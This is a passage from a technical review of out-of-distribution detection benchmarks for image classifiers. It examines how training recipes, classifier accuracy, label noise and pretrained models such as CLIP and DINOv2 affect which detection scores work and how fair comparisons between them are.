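The interaction between recipe and score accounts for more variance than their separate effects, which together account for 16.77%. The average performance of a recipe and of a score therefore isn't enough to predict how well the pair will work. The interaction's share rises to about a third without the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every score struggles, and falls to 16.5% without the far-OOD sets.

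Some of that 21.05% is seed variance. The study has only one checkpoint per recipe, so its results can't show whether a recipe suits ReAct or whether that one network happened to. The significance tests don't separate the two either, because they compare the interaction with differences between test sets in the same category.

The 56 checkpoints do give a hint about the size of the seed effect. Adversarial training at a strength of zero is just ordinary training, and at the lowest strengths it is nearly so. The original baseline and the four networks with strengths from 0 to 0.05 have average AUROCs between 88.4% and 89.1%, while the full set runs from 70.6% to 89.7%. Most of the differences in these averages therefore probably come from the recipes. Averaging over 21 scores could still hide large seed effects on one of them. (Two other entries, StyleAugment and a recipe that trains on stylised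 and then on ordinary images, have identical accuracy and calibration error, so they may be the same checkpoint counted twice.)

### Specialists and generalists

SCALE, the relative of ASH that rescales all activations, had the best mean rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. GRAM had a mean rank of 6.54. It compares correlations between features at several depths of the network with the range seen in training images. Their 95% intervals overlap (4.08 to 6.22 for SCALE and 5.84 to 7.24 for GRAM), so their order is uncertain.

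SCALE's results ranged from excellent on some networks to mediocre on others. GRAM was steadier, and so was fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes. On average, GRAM's AUROC was 1.74 points lower on the other recipes than on the original baseline, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best, or nearly so, on the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that these scores have become specialised to the kind of network their developers tested them on.

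A mean rank also depends on which recipes are in the collection. More than a quarter of these networks were trained adversarially, which few practitioners do, and only one used the newer recipe from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. For someone using that network, the detectors' results on it are more relevant than their average over all 56 networks.

### Why newer recipes weaken some scores

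To find out why, Krumpl and colleagues examined four networks more closely: the baseline, one that used MixUp, one that used CutMix, and one trained with TorchVision 2, the newer torchvision recipe. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses both MixUp and CutMix, along with stronger augmentation, weight averaging over time, and label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. The last two columns give FPR95 on iNaturalist's plant photographs.

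| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC, all scores | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 76.19% | 89.07% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Classifier accuracy rises from row to row while every measure of detection gets worse. ReAct makes about half as many errors as the maximum logit on the baseline network but more errors on the TorchVision 2 network, where it wrongly accepts 89% of the plants, compared with 95% for a score that carries no information.

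The blended labels probably explain much of the effect on logits. With ordinary labels, raising the correct logit always lowers the loss. But if an image is 60% dog and 40% cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by only $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The network learns to give moderate logits, and the ranges for ID and OOD images overlap more.

The training recipe also changes the penultimate-layer features. The baseline's features have 2.9 times the mean length and 4.2 times the total variance of the TorchVision 2 network's features. The share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times higher in the TorchVision 2 network. ReAct clips the activation spikes that OOD images produce. It relies on a pattern seen in the baseline, where ID images activate the features fairly evenly and OOD images produce lower but more erratic activations. This pattern fades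 under the newer recipes, so clipping becomes less useful.

The same change can undermine SCALE, which, like ASH, uses the factor $e^{s_1/s_2}$. If the smaller activations are already close to zero, the sums before and after pruning ($s_1$ and $s_2$) are nearly equal, so the factor is about 2.7 for every image and no longer helps to tell ID from OOD.

Scores based on distances or on broader statistics of the features, such as KNN, GRAM and RMDS, held up better, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks with heavy regularisation. They saw the same division in a small check on four vision transformers. But GRAM may be less dependable on other architectures. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, a study of label noise, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) found that GRAM did well on ResNet-18 but often scored below chance on two other kinds of network.

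These results limit what OpenOOD can show about ImageNet-1K. The torchvision network it used for its post-hoc results appears to be the baseline here. It has the third-highest mean AUROC of the 56 networks, behind only AugMix and AutoAugment, so the post-hoc detectors had an unusually favourable starting point. Several of the training-time methods started from the same weights, and nobody knows how the two families would compare if both started from TorchVision 2.

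Krumpl and colleagues tested no network trained specifically for OOD detection, so their study can't show how the training recipe affects the comparison between post-hoc and training-time detectors. Until someone tests a method such as LogitNorm with both an old and a new recipe, anyone claiming that post-hoc detectors do better on ImageNet-1K should specify that the result is for the original recipe.

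Post-hoc detectors don't change the accuracy of a network that is already trained, but the study also weakens this argument for using them. A team that chooses TorchVision 2 for its extra 4.7 points of accuracy loses almost 15 points of AUROC on average across the scores, though less if it picks a suitable score.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Several earlier studies found that better classifiers are also better detectors. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained three methods on small image datasets, holding out some classes as unknown. Accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Each point was one method on one dataset, so part of this correlation arises because some datasets are easier for both tasks.

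Their ImageNet results avoid this problem because every network had the same known classes. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for those that don't. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers, mainly with MSP. They found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC, but among the most accurate fifth, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Accuracy therefore predicts detection performance less well in the range where most users now choose a network. The classifiers also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, any of which could improve both accuracy and detection.

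Wang and colleagues report that classifier accuracy and detection performance are positively related on small datasets and inversely related on large ones. Krumpl and colleagues object that the inverse relation comes from a narrow set of models. In their data, AUROC rises with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% (a rank correlation of 0.38) and then declines slightly (−0.08). The correlation over all 56 networks is 0.04, which obscures both trends.

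Those correlations pool every score and test set, which obscures how closely accuracy is related to average detection. Based on the averages in the supplement, the rank correlation between the two is 0.96 across the 15 networks with adversarial training and −0.58 across the 27 networks at or above the baseline's accuracy.

Neither trend shows that accuracy itself affects AUROC. Stronger adversarial training lowers both, which could fully explain the rise. The decline comes mainly from a difference between two groups of recipes: the ten newer recipes average 81.7% AUROC, while the 15 augmentation recipes above the baseline average 87.5%. Within each group, accuracy correlates only weakly with AUROC (−0.16 for the newer recipes and −0.07 for augmentation), so the type of recipe is more useful here than accuracy for predicting AUROC.

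Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting OOD inputs. A network that minimised cross-entropy on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence would match how often it is right. More accurate networks should be closer to this ideal, and a calibrated network should be less confident about unfamiliar classes. The last step is weak, because calibration on ID images doesn't constrain confidence on OOD images.

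With the recent recipes, more accurate networks are also no longer reliably better calibrated. The two most accurate networks in Krumpl's collection have an average gap of more than 40 points between confidence and accuracy. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. The network trained with recipe D from the timm library of image models has 79.95% accuracy and a calibration gap of only 3 points, but its mean AUROC is 83.5%, well below the baseline's.

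### When better training erases a method's lead

Accuracy is still worth checking, because a badly trained baseline can make a new method look good. Vaze and colleagues show that this effect can be large. In the published results they started from, ARPL+CS averaged 93.0% AUROC over six benchmarks, against 79.0% for cross-entropy with MSP. They then retrained the cross-entropy network for longer, with better augmentation and label smoothing.

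The better training alone raised the baseline to 92.8%, and switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised it to 94.6%. ARPL+CS with the improved training reached 94.5%. A lead of 14 points had disappeared, and almost all of the change came from giving the baseline a better recipe. (Label smoothing helped here even though it is one of the ingredients of TorchVision 2, which is another sign that an ingredient's effect depends on the dataset and the rest of the recipe.)

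Vaze and colleagues also compared ARPL with cross-entropy on larger images, using networks with similar accuracy. On ImageNet, where accuracy was 78.2% for ARPL and 78.8% for cross-entropy, ARPL led by 0.6 points on the easy unknown classes and 1.2 on the hard ones. On bird species, where accuracy was 85.9% and 86.2%, ARPL trailed by 4.8 and 3.8 points. They call the overall difference negligible, which describes the ImageNet results better than the bird results. Each network also used its own detection score, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training.

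### Comparing networks with the same accuracy

If accuracy explained a gain in detection, networks with equal accuracy should detect about equally well. Krumpl's checkpoints include several such matches:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | 79.07% |
| SupCon (contrastive training with labels) | 77.37% | 79.02% |
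| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |

The first five are within 0.3 points of one another in accuracy but differ by up to 10.7 points in AUROC. The last two are even closer in accuracy but differ by nine points in AUROC. At these levels, accuracy is a poor explanation for the differences in AUROC between recipes.

A researcher with a new training-time method can compare it with a control of matching accuracy, for example by stopping the stronger network's training early. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) compares two vision transformers, one pretrained with labels and one without. The one pretrained with labels was more accurate after fine-tuning, so the paper also includes a version of it fine-tuned for fewer steps, with about the same accuracy as the other. The remaining difference in AUROC is then easier to attribute to the pretraining.

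Early stopping is an imperfect way to match accuracy because the length of training can itself affect detection. It is safer to match in more than one way, for instance with a shorter schedule and with weaker augmentation, and check whether the result changes.

Matching on accuracy can also remove part of a real benefit. If a method teaches the network features that improve both accuracy and detection, comparing it with an equally accurate control subtracts some of the improvement in detection. A researcher can use the matched comparison to test whether the method does more than improve the classifier. A hospital choosing between two systems doesn't need that comparison, since it gets the better classifier as well.

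### Scoring correct and incorrect images separately

Accuracy can also raise AUROC through simple arithmetic. AUROC is an average over ID images, so it is exactly a weighted average of the results for correctly and incorrectly classified ones. If a network's accuracy is $a$, then

$$A = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ compares only the correctly classified ID images with the OOD images, and $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ only the misclassified ones. Krumpl and colleagues report these values for three scores, along with how well each score separates correct from incorrect ID images:

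| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Incorrect ID against OOD | Correct against incorrect ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is much worse at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images than from correctly classified ones, because the network tends to assign low confidence to both OOD and misclassified images. The gap between the two AUROCs is 23 points, so each extra point of accuracy raises MSP's overall AUROC by about 0.23 points even if neither of the two changes. GRAM has no such gap, so higher accuracy alone does not raise its AUROC.

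The change from network 0 to network 1 splits into an accuracy part and a detection part:

$$A_1 - A_0 = (a_1-a_0)\,(A_{\text{correct},0}-A_{\text{incorrect},0}) + a_1\,\Delta A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a_1)\,\Delta A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in each component. AugMix is 1.44 points more accurate than the baseline, so with MSP's typical gap of 23 points, the first term would be about 0.33 points. In OpenOOD, AugMix raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 1.47 points, which suggests that accuracy accounts directly for roughly a fifth of the gain. This is only an estimate, because the gap is a typical value for many networks and OOD categories.

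Most of the training-time methods in OpenOOD slightly lower classifier accuracy, so any detection gain they show comes despite that drop.

The split has its own limitation because the two networks classify different images correctly. A more accurate network's remaining errors are probably on harder images, so $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ can fall even if detection has not got worse. A researcher can avoid this by also comparing the networks on the ID images that both classify correctly.

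A low $A_{\text{incorrect}}$ isn't always a fault. If a hospital's classifier is about to give a wrong diagnosis, flagging the scan is useful even though its class is familiar. MSP often flags misclassified images, while GRAM is no better than chance at detecting them. Which behaviour is preferable depends on whether the detector should catch unfamiliar inputs or all likely mistakes.

### What label noise adds

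Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the same split to explain why classifier accuracy and detection performance are often correlated. They trained three small architectures on 22 sets of labels, some clean and some with errors, using three seeds each. They saved the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and the last checkpoint from every run, which gave 396 classifiers, and tested 20 post-hoc scores on each. With only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points.

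The correlation with accuracy was strongest for MSP and generally weaker for scores that use earlier layers. On misclassified ID images, MSP's median AUROC was about 50%, no better than chance, and it hardly depended on the network's accuracy. So as label errors lowered accuracy, more ID images were misclassified, and MSP couldn't separate those from OOD images.

This explanation doesn't fully apply to Krumpl's networks. Their MSP results on misclassified images are well above chance, and accuracy is only weakly related to AUROC even on correctly classified images. For the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the gap between correctly classified and misclassified images almost disappears. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues varied accuracy mainly through label errors, whereas Krumpl's training recipes change the features in many other ways.

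The label-noise study also found that classifiers trained with the same share of wrong labels could have similar accuracy but differ in detection performance, depending on the pattern of errors. Spreading the errors evenly over all images and classes usually harmed detection most. On CIFAR-100, the best AUROC for the maximum logit was 73.6% with real annotators' mistakes and 67.0% with evenly spread ones.

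Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one improved detection for almost all the scores. A training-time method that stops early could therefore beat an ordinary network trained to the end because of early stopping alone, especially if the labels are noisy.

### Choosing a set of recipes

Since post-hoc scores need no training, testing a new one on several public checkpoints takes little compute. The selection should include recipes that change the features in different ways, along with some of similar accuracy. For ImageNet, a reasonable set would be:

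| ResNet-50 checkpoint | Accuracy | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 76.19% | Allows comparison with most published results |
| AugMix | 77.63% | Highest mean AUROC of the 56 |
| MixUp | 77.55% | Same accuracy as AugMix, more compressed features |
| timm A3 | 77.45% | Same accuracy again, much weaker detection |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | Very sparse features and the highest accuracy |
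| DINO | 75.32% | Features learned without labels |
| Adversarial training, strength 3 | 62.86% | Low accuracy |
| One network trained for OOD detection, such as LogitNorm | Varies | Missing from Krumpl's collection |

The researcher should choose the set of recipes before seeing any results and hold out two or three until the score's design is finished. Otherwise the score can overfit to eight recipes instead of one.

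A set of recipes this small can reveal failures but gives only a rough average. GRAM's change from the baseline had a standard deviation of 3.24 points across recipes, so its average over eight randomly chosen ones would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Reporting the result for every recipe, including the worst, is therefore better than reporting a single mean. At least two recipes also need repeated training runs with different seeds, which is easier on ImageNet-200 because most recipes have only one public ImageNet-1K checkpoint.

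The set of networks tested should include every architecture the claim is meant to cover. Galil and colleagues found that switching from maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit worsened detection for most of their networks but improved it by 10.6% for one vision transformer. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) found that the type of pretraining strongly affects which score works well on a vision transformer.

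A training-time method needs a smaller version of the same test. Its developers can train networks with one old recipe and one recent recipe, each with and without the new loss. If the gain appears only with the old recipe, the method may not help someone who already has a network trained with a newer recipe.

### Choosing a detector for one network

A user with a single network only needs a way to pick a score that works for that network. One approach is Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's shortlist, which is based on the geometry of the network's features. *MetaOOD* (2024) describes another, which trains a model on the past results of many detectors and uses it to predict the best one for a new pair of ID and OOD datasets. A user who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can't supply the OOD dataset.

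Comparing scores on validation images is a more direct way to choose, though the ranking can depend on which OOD images the validation set contains. The held-out-class method of Mondal and colleagues needs no OOD images and could in principle rank scores as well as settings.

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) chose among nine detectors on frozen networks trained on images and text. Their system uses language models to decide which detectors to run on each image, and weights the detectors by their AUROC on a small labelled sample from the setting where they will be used. A detector at or below chance on that sample gets no weight. The local sample matters because detector rankings can reverse completely between domains. One score had an AUROC of 97.7% with everyday objects as ID and plant photographs as OOD, but 31.2% on images of colorectal tissue.

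On the tissue images, the system reached 76.3%. Picking detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%, so the benefit came from the labelled sample, and the language models' choices added nothing. The best single detector reached 79.9%, and the user could have looked for it with the same labelled sample. The weighting worked with as few as 50 labelled images, but these included OOD examples from the deployment domain, so they count as OOD tuning data in a comparison with other detectors.

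## Comparisons that start from large pretrained models

Instead of training a classifier from scratch, many developers now take a large model that someone else has trained on hundreds of millions of images and adapt it to their own classes. One such model, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar feature vectors. Another, DINOv2, is an image encoder trained on images without labels or captions. A detector built on either model can keep some parts frozen and train others, so "post-hoc" and "training-time" no longer describe two clearly separate groups.

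### From zero-shot use to full fine-tuning

Zero-shot use trains nothing. The user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" for each ID class, and CLIP's text encoder turns it into a vector $t_k$. With $g(x)$ as the image's feature vector, the cosine similarity

$$s_k(x) = \frac{g(x)\cdot t_k}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

plays the part of a logit, and the class with the largest similarity is the prediction. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't classify this way.

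A linear probe trains one linear layer on the frozen image features. Prompt tuning keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen and replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors. CoOp learns one set of these vectors for all images, and CoCoOp adds a small network that shifts them for each image.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) change the encoder itself, but only slightly. They add the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$ and train only $B$ and $A$, whereas full fine-tuning updates every weight. For a 768-by-768 matrix at rank 4, the setting in *TrustLoRA* (2025), this means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Removing $BA$ restores the original model.

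Linear probes and prompt tuning do not change the image features, so any KNN score computed on those features stays the same. LoRA and full fine-tuning can change every score.

CLIP also has its own version of MSP, called maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

With CLIP's default temperature of 0.01, this score is the ordinary MSP. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 differ by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$ after scaling and exponentiation, so the score depends mostly on the gap between the best class and the runner-up. At a temperature of 1, the factor is only 1.05, and the score is approximately $\frac{1}{K}\big(1 + (\max_k s_k - \bar{s})/\tau\big)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. It then ranks inputs by how far the highest similarity exceeds the average.

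### When the model may already know the OOD classes

An apple is OOD for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network both because it belongs to none of the ten classes and because the network never trained on images of apples. CLIP almost certainly was trained on images of apples. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, define OOD by the ID classes alone, whatever the pretraining data contained. This keeps the task well defined, but a good result may no longer show that the detector can handle kinds of inputs the model never trained on.

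*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the same problem for accuracy under changed conditions. If pretraining covered some of the test data, a drop in performance measures how far the test data is from the training and pretraining data combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust just because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

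OpenOOD's SSB-hard test set takes its categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably learned, as labeled classes, many of the categories that the test treats as unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors in their comparison. Better features, familiarity with the test classes, or both could explain that result.

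Whether this exposure is a flaw depends on the OOD inputs expected in deployment. The benefit will carry over if they are everyday objects, but it may not if they are subjects that web images rarely show. On the Almond task of *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, standard zero-shot CLIP classified only 20.34% of ID images correctly, and three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones.

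Using the same pretrained model for every method in a comparison gives them all the same exposure to pretraining data. The comparison can still be unfair, because some methods may preserve more of what the model learned than others. For example, full fine-tuning might overwrite what CLIP learned about apples while a linear probe keeps it. The probe's lead would then shrink on classes missing from CLIP's pretraining data.

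When the pretraining data is public, other researchers can search it for the test classes. They can't do this for CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's training images. Even with public data, searching the captions would miss objects that no caption mentions.

### Early results from OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues included a first test of these models in OpenOOD v1.5. They compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers, all using the ViT-Base vision transformer: one trained on ImageNet-1K with labels, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe on DINOv2. They used only two scores, MSP and the maximum logit.

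The DINOv2 probe had higher accuracy than the supervised network and was better at detecting both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. Zero-shot CLIP was much better than the supervised network on far-OOD inputs, but its near-OOD results were mixed. The team considered it too early to draw conclusions about CLIP because most existing detectors don't work with a zero-shot model.

Fine-tuning was deliberately left out of the test, and the three networks were trained on very different data. The results therefore suggest that DINOv2's features are good for detection, but not that freezing them is better than fine-tuning them.

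### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, from the 655 images they had identified in ImageNet's validation set as belonging to none of its classes. The ID and OOD images come from the same collection, so a detector is less able to rely on differences in framing or resolution. They applied 21 post-hoc scores to eight classifiers. The table gives each classifier's lowest FPR95.

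| Classifier | Adaptation to ImageNet-1K | Parameters | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Linear probe | 6.7 billion | 64.4% |
| EVA02-L | Full fine-tuning | 305 million | 65.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Full fine-tuning | 198 million | 67.8% |
| DINOv2-g | Linear probe | 1.1 billion | 68.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning | 87 million | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Full fine-tuning | 89 million | 69.2% |
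| SwinV2-B | Full fine-tuning | 88 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Trained on ImageNet-1K only | 26 million | 80.2% |

Even the best combination accepts almost two thirds of the OOD images. On the hand-checked NINCO set, EVA02-L's best FPR95 is 16.9%. (The ResNet-50 uses timm's A1 recipe, which had a lower mean AUROC than the original baseline in Krumpl and colleagues' collection.)

The DINOv3 probe's lead over EVA02-L is about four images, and it depends on choosing the best score for each model after seeing the results. When both models use the same score, EVA02-L has the lower FPR95 for 18 of the 21 scores.

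The AUROC ranking also depends on the score, so a study that used only one score could have found either model clearly better. The DINOv3 probe has a higher AUROC than EVA02-L with the energy score, 79.2 to 68.9, but a lower one with Mahalanobis++, 76.3 to 83.8. Mahalanobis++ computes the Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to length one. The probe has the higher AUROC under eight scores and EVA02-L under 13.

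This design can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The DINOv3 model is 22 times as large as EVA02-L, and the two also differ in pretraining data, pretraining method and architecture. A controlled test would put a linear probe on EVA02-L's pretrained weights, or fine-tune DINOv3.

The study's closest comparison is between zero-shot and fully fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's CLIP-B/16. The best FPR95 is 87.0% zero-shot and 77.1% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. But the fine-tuned version takes images with about three times as many pixels, and its result is the best of 21 scores, compared with seven for the zero-shot version.

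A different kind of score reverses even this result. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the zero-shot models a list of negative labels, names of things outside the ID classes, and scored each image by the share of its similarity that fell on ID names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k} e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\hat{s}_m(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $\hat{s}_m$ is the similarity to negative label $m$. When GPT-5.4 supplied 20 lookalike labels for each ID class, zero-shot CLIP-B/16 reached 73.4%, better than the fine-tuned version. The best result for any zero-shot model was about 51%. These labels are a text counterpart of outlier data, and the fine-tuned classifiers were not given them.

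The team also tried the true names of the OOD classes as negative labels. Nobody could do this in deployment, but it lowered the average FPR95 of the eight zero-shot models from 58.6% to 13.8%. The models could evidently recognise most of these objects when given their names, so the classes were not new to the models even though they were outside the ID list.

Two further pairs of models keep more of the setup fixed. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two CLIP models, pretrained on different data, that developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K both directly and after an intermediate stage on ImageNet-12k, a version with about 12,000 classes. The intermediate stage lowered FPR95 from 77.1% to 73.9% for one model and from 77.1% to 73.4% for the other, while accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. Fine-tuning data can therefore affect detection with hardly any change in accuracy. The reason is unclear,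 since the extra classes may include some of the OOD ones.

### One CLIP model, several adaptations

Ming and Li ran the first systematic study to hold the pretrained model fixed. They adapted one CLIP-B/16 with 16 labelled images per class and tested each version with several scores. Besides CoOp and CoCoOp, they used Tip-Adapter, which stores the features of the labelled images and sums an input's similarity to those features and its text similarity. Tip-Adapter needs no training, but a variant, Tip-Adapter-F, trains the stored features. None of these methods changes the image encoder, so the study covers only light adaptation.

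The table shows the average FPR95 in percent. The ID dataset is Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and the OOD images show scenes, textures and plants.

| Adaptation | MSP | MCM | Maximum similarity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.88 | 15.28 | 37.96 | 58.61 |
| Tip-Adapter | 16.15 | 6.19 | 13.86 | 17.70 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 20.05 | 6.07 | 14.78 | 17.26 |
| CoOp | 26.66 | 6.41 | 8.35 | 10.46 |
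| CoCoOp | 19.13 | 5.02 | 5.94 | 10.65 |
| Linear probe | 14.04 | Not reported | Not reported | 21.37 |

Ming and Li conclude that adaptation improves detection when the score is suitable. CoOp raises FPR95 by 8.8 points under MSP but lowers it by 8.9 under MCM. Its effect on AUROC also depends on the score but is smaller, with a loss of 0.6 points under MSP and a gain of 1.4 under MCM. CoOp also raises FPR95 under MSP and lowers it under MCM when the ID data are photographs of food or of cars.

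MSP and MCM differ only in temperature, so the choice of temperature determines whether prompt tuning appears to help or harm OOD detection. This is probably because CoOp minimises cross-entropy at CLIP's default temperature. With only 16 training images per class, it can push the highest softmax probability at that temperature close to 100% for both ID and OOD inputs.

(The average can also mislead. For KL matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, the paper gives zero-shot CLIP an average FPR95 of 14.02%. The four test sets it lists average 8.46%, which would put zero-shot CLIP ahead of CoOp's 9.40% instead of behind it.)

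The linear probe has the lowest FPR95 of all six under MSP. Ming and Li judge its scores inferior to MCM scores and suspect overfitting. But MCM's temperature needs tuning for each dataset, and the table has no result for a probe with a tuned temperature. Without that result, it is unclear whether prompt tuning or the temperature explains the difference.

The training budgets also differ, since each method follows its developers' recipe. On about 1,600 training images, CoOp trains for 100 epochs (5,000 steps), CoCoOp for ten epochs (16,000 steps with one image each), and Tip-Adapter-F for 20 epochs (about 130 steps). Ming and Li do not report how much results vary between seeds, so the 1.4-point difference between CoOp and CoCoOp under MCM could be due to chance.

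### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have fixed some of these weaknesses, but none of those below combines a fixed starting model, several scores, matched budgets and repeated runs across the whole range of adaptations. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes the prompt-tuning methods CoOp and LoCoOp, which can use the same scores as zero-shot CLIP, and averages its prompt-tuned results over three seeds.

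*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) is a good example of a matched budget. It compares ways of training the final layer on frozen features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It tunes each method separately for each dataset under the same 30,000-step budget and scores them all with MSP. Because the features are identical, any difference in detection must come from the final layer and its training. The result applies only to scores that use that layer.

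There is less evidence on full fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that frozen DINOv2 with KNN was a strong detector, and that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD sets. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can discard useful features, but the result comes from one fine-tuning recipe and may not hold for others.

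The comparison is cleaner for text. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list earlier results that use the same Mahalanobis-based score on the text encoder BERT, both frozen and after further training. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, further training raised AUROC from 76.7% to 82.1%. BERT was trained both to predict hidden words in ID text and to tell ID text from an auxiliary dataset, so part of the gain may come from outlier data.

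Barkley and colleagues' new score, ReSCOPED, did nearly as well on the frozen encoder, reaching 81.5%. It trains a small separate network on the frozen features to measure how typical an input is. On a second benchmark, with film reviews as the ID data, ReSCOPED reached 80.2%, while the older score reached 93.3% on frozen BERT and 98.1% after further training.

They also compared ReSCOPED with a Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels, on three sizes of frozen DINOv3. These are the near-OOD AUROCs for ImageNet-200:

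| Frozen model | Mahalanobis without labels | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| DINOv3 Base | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3 Large | 88.7% | 88.2% |

Which of the two scores is better depends on model size, and the gap almost disappears at the largest size. Barkley and colleagues argue that the choice of detector matters less as features improve. That may hold for these two scores, but AUROCs on Fi-ImageNet-1k ranged from 52.1% to 81.0% across the 21 scores on the much larger DINOv3-7B probe.

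DINOv3 Large also beats RankOOD's 85.30%, the best ImageNet-200 near-OOD result quoted earlier. That matters to a user choosing a system, but it is little evidence about frozen versus trained detectors, because RankOOD's result came from a different network without DINOv3's huge pretraining set. Nobody in this comparison applied a training-time method to DINOv3.

### A fair baseline for each adaptation

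A researcher needs a less adapted version of the same model to find out whether an adaptation helps. If the adaptation uses a special OOD loss, the researcher can test the effect of that loss only against a control in which the same parts were trained with the ordinary loss.

| Method under test | Baseline for the adaptation | Control for a special loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot with a new score | Same model, class names and prompts with MCM and maximum similarity | Not needed, since nothing trains |
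| Linear probe | KNN and Mahalanobis on the same frozen features | Cross-entropy probe with the same steps and trials |
| Prompt tuning | Zero-shot use with the same score | Cross-entropy prompt tuning on the same images |
| LoRA | Linear probe on the same checkpoint | Adapters of the same rank in the same layers, with cross-entropy |
| Full fine-tuning | Linear probe on the same checkpoint | Plain fine-tuning control |

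Every version should get the same search over scores and temperatures. If one method uses negative labels, the others should get the same list wherever they can use it. TrustLoRA makes the comparison fairer by reporting results for training-time methods both from scratch and with LoRA, and by applying post-hoc scores to a LoRA-tuned model instead of an untuned one.

Someone who only wants the best system may do better to combine adaptations than to choose among them. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines the predictions of an ordinary classifier, zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe on CLIP features, and reports better results than classical or CLIP-based detectors alone. The probe and zero-shot CLIP can share one pass through the image encoder, so most of the extra running time comes from the second network.

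Repeating runs of the lighter methods takes little compute, because researchers can compute the frozen image features once and reuse them. With 16 images per class, each repeat should use new images as well as a new seed, since an unlucky choice of examples can matter as much as the order of training. The spread across these runs still applies to only one pretrained model. Few teams could afford to train CLIP five times, so the practical way to test a broader claim is to repeat the comparison on several public models.

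## A worked audit: the SCALE score and ISH training

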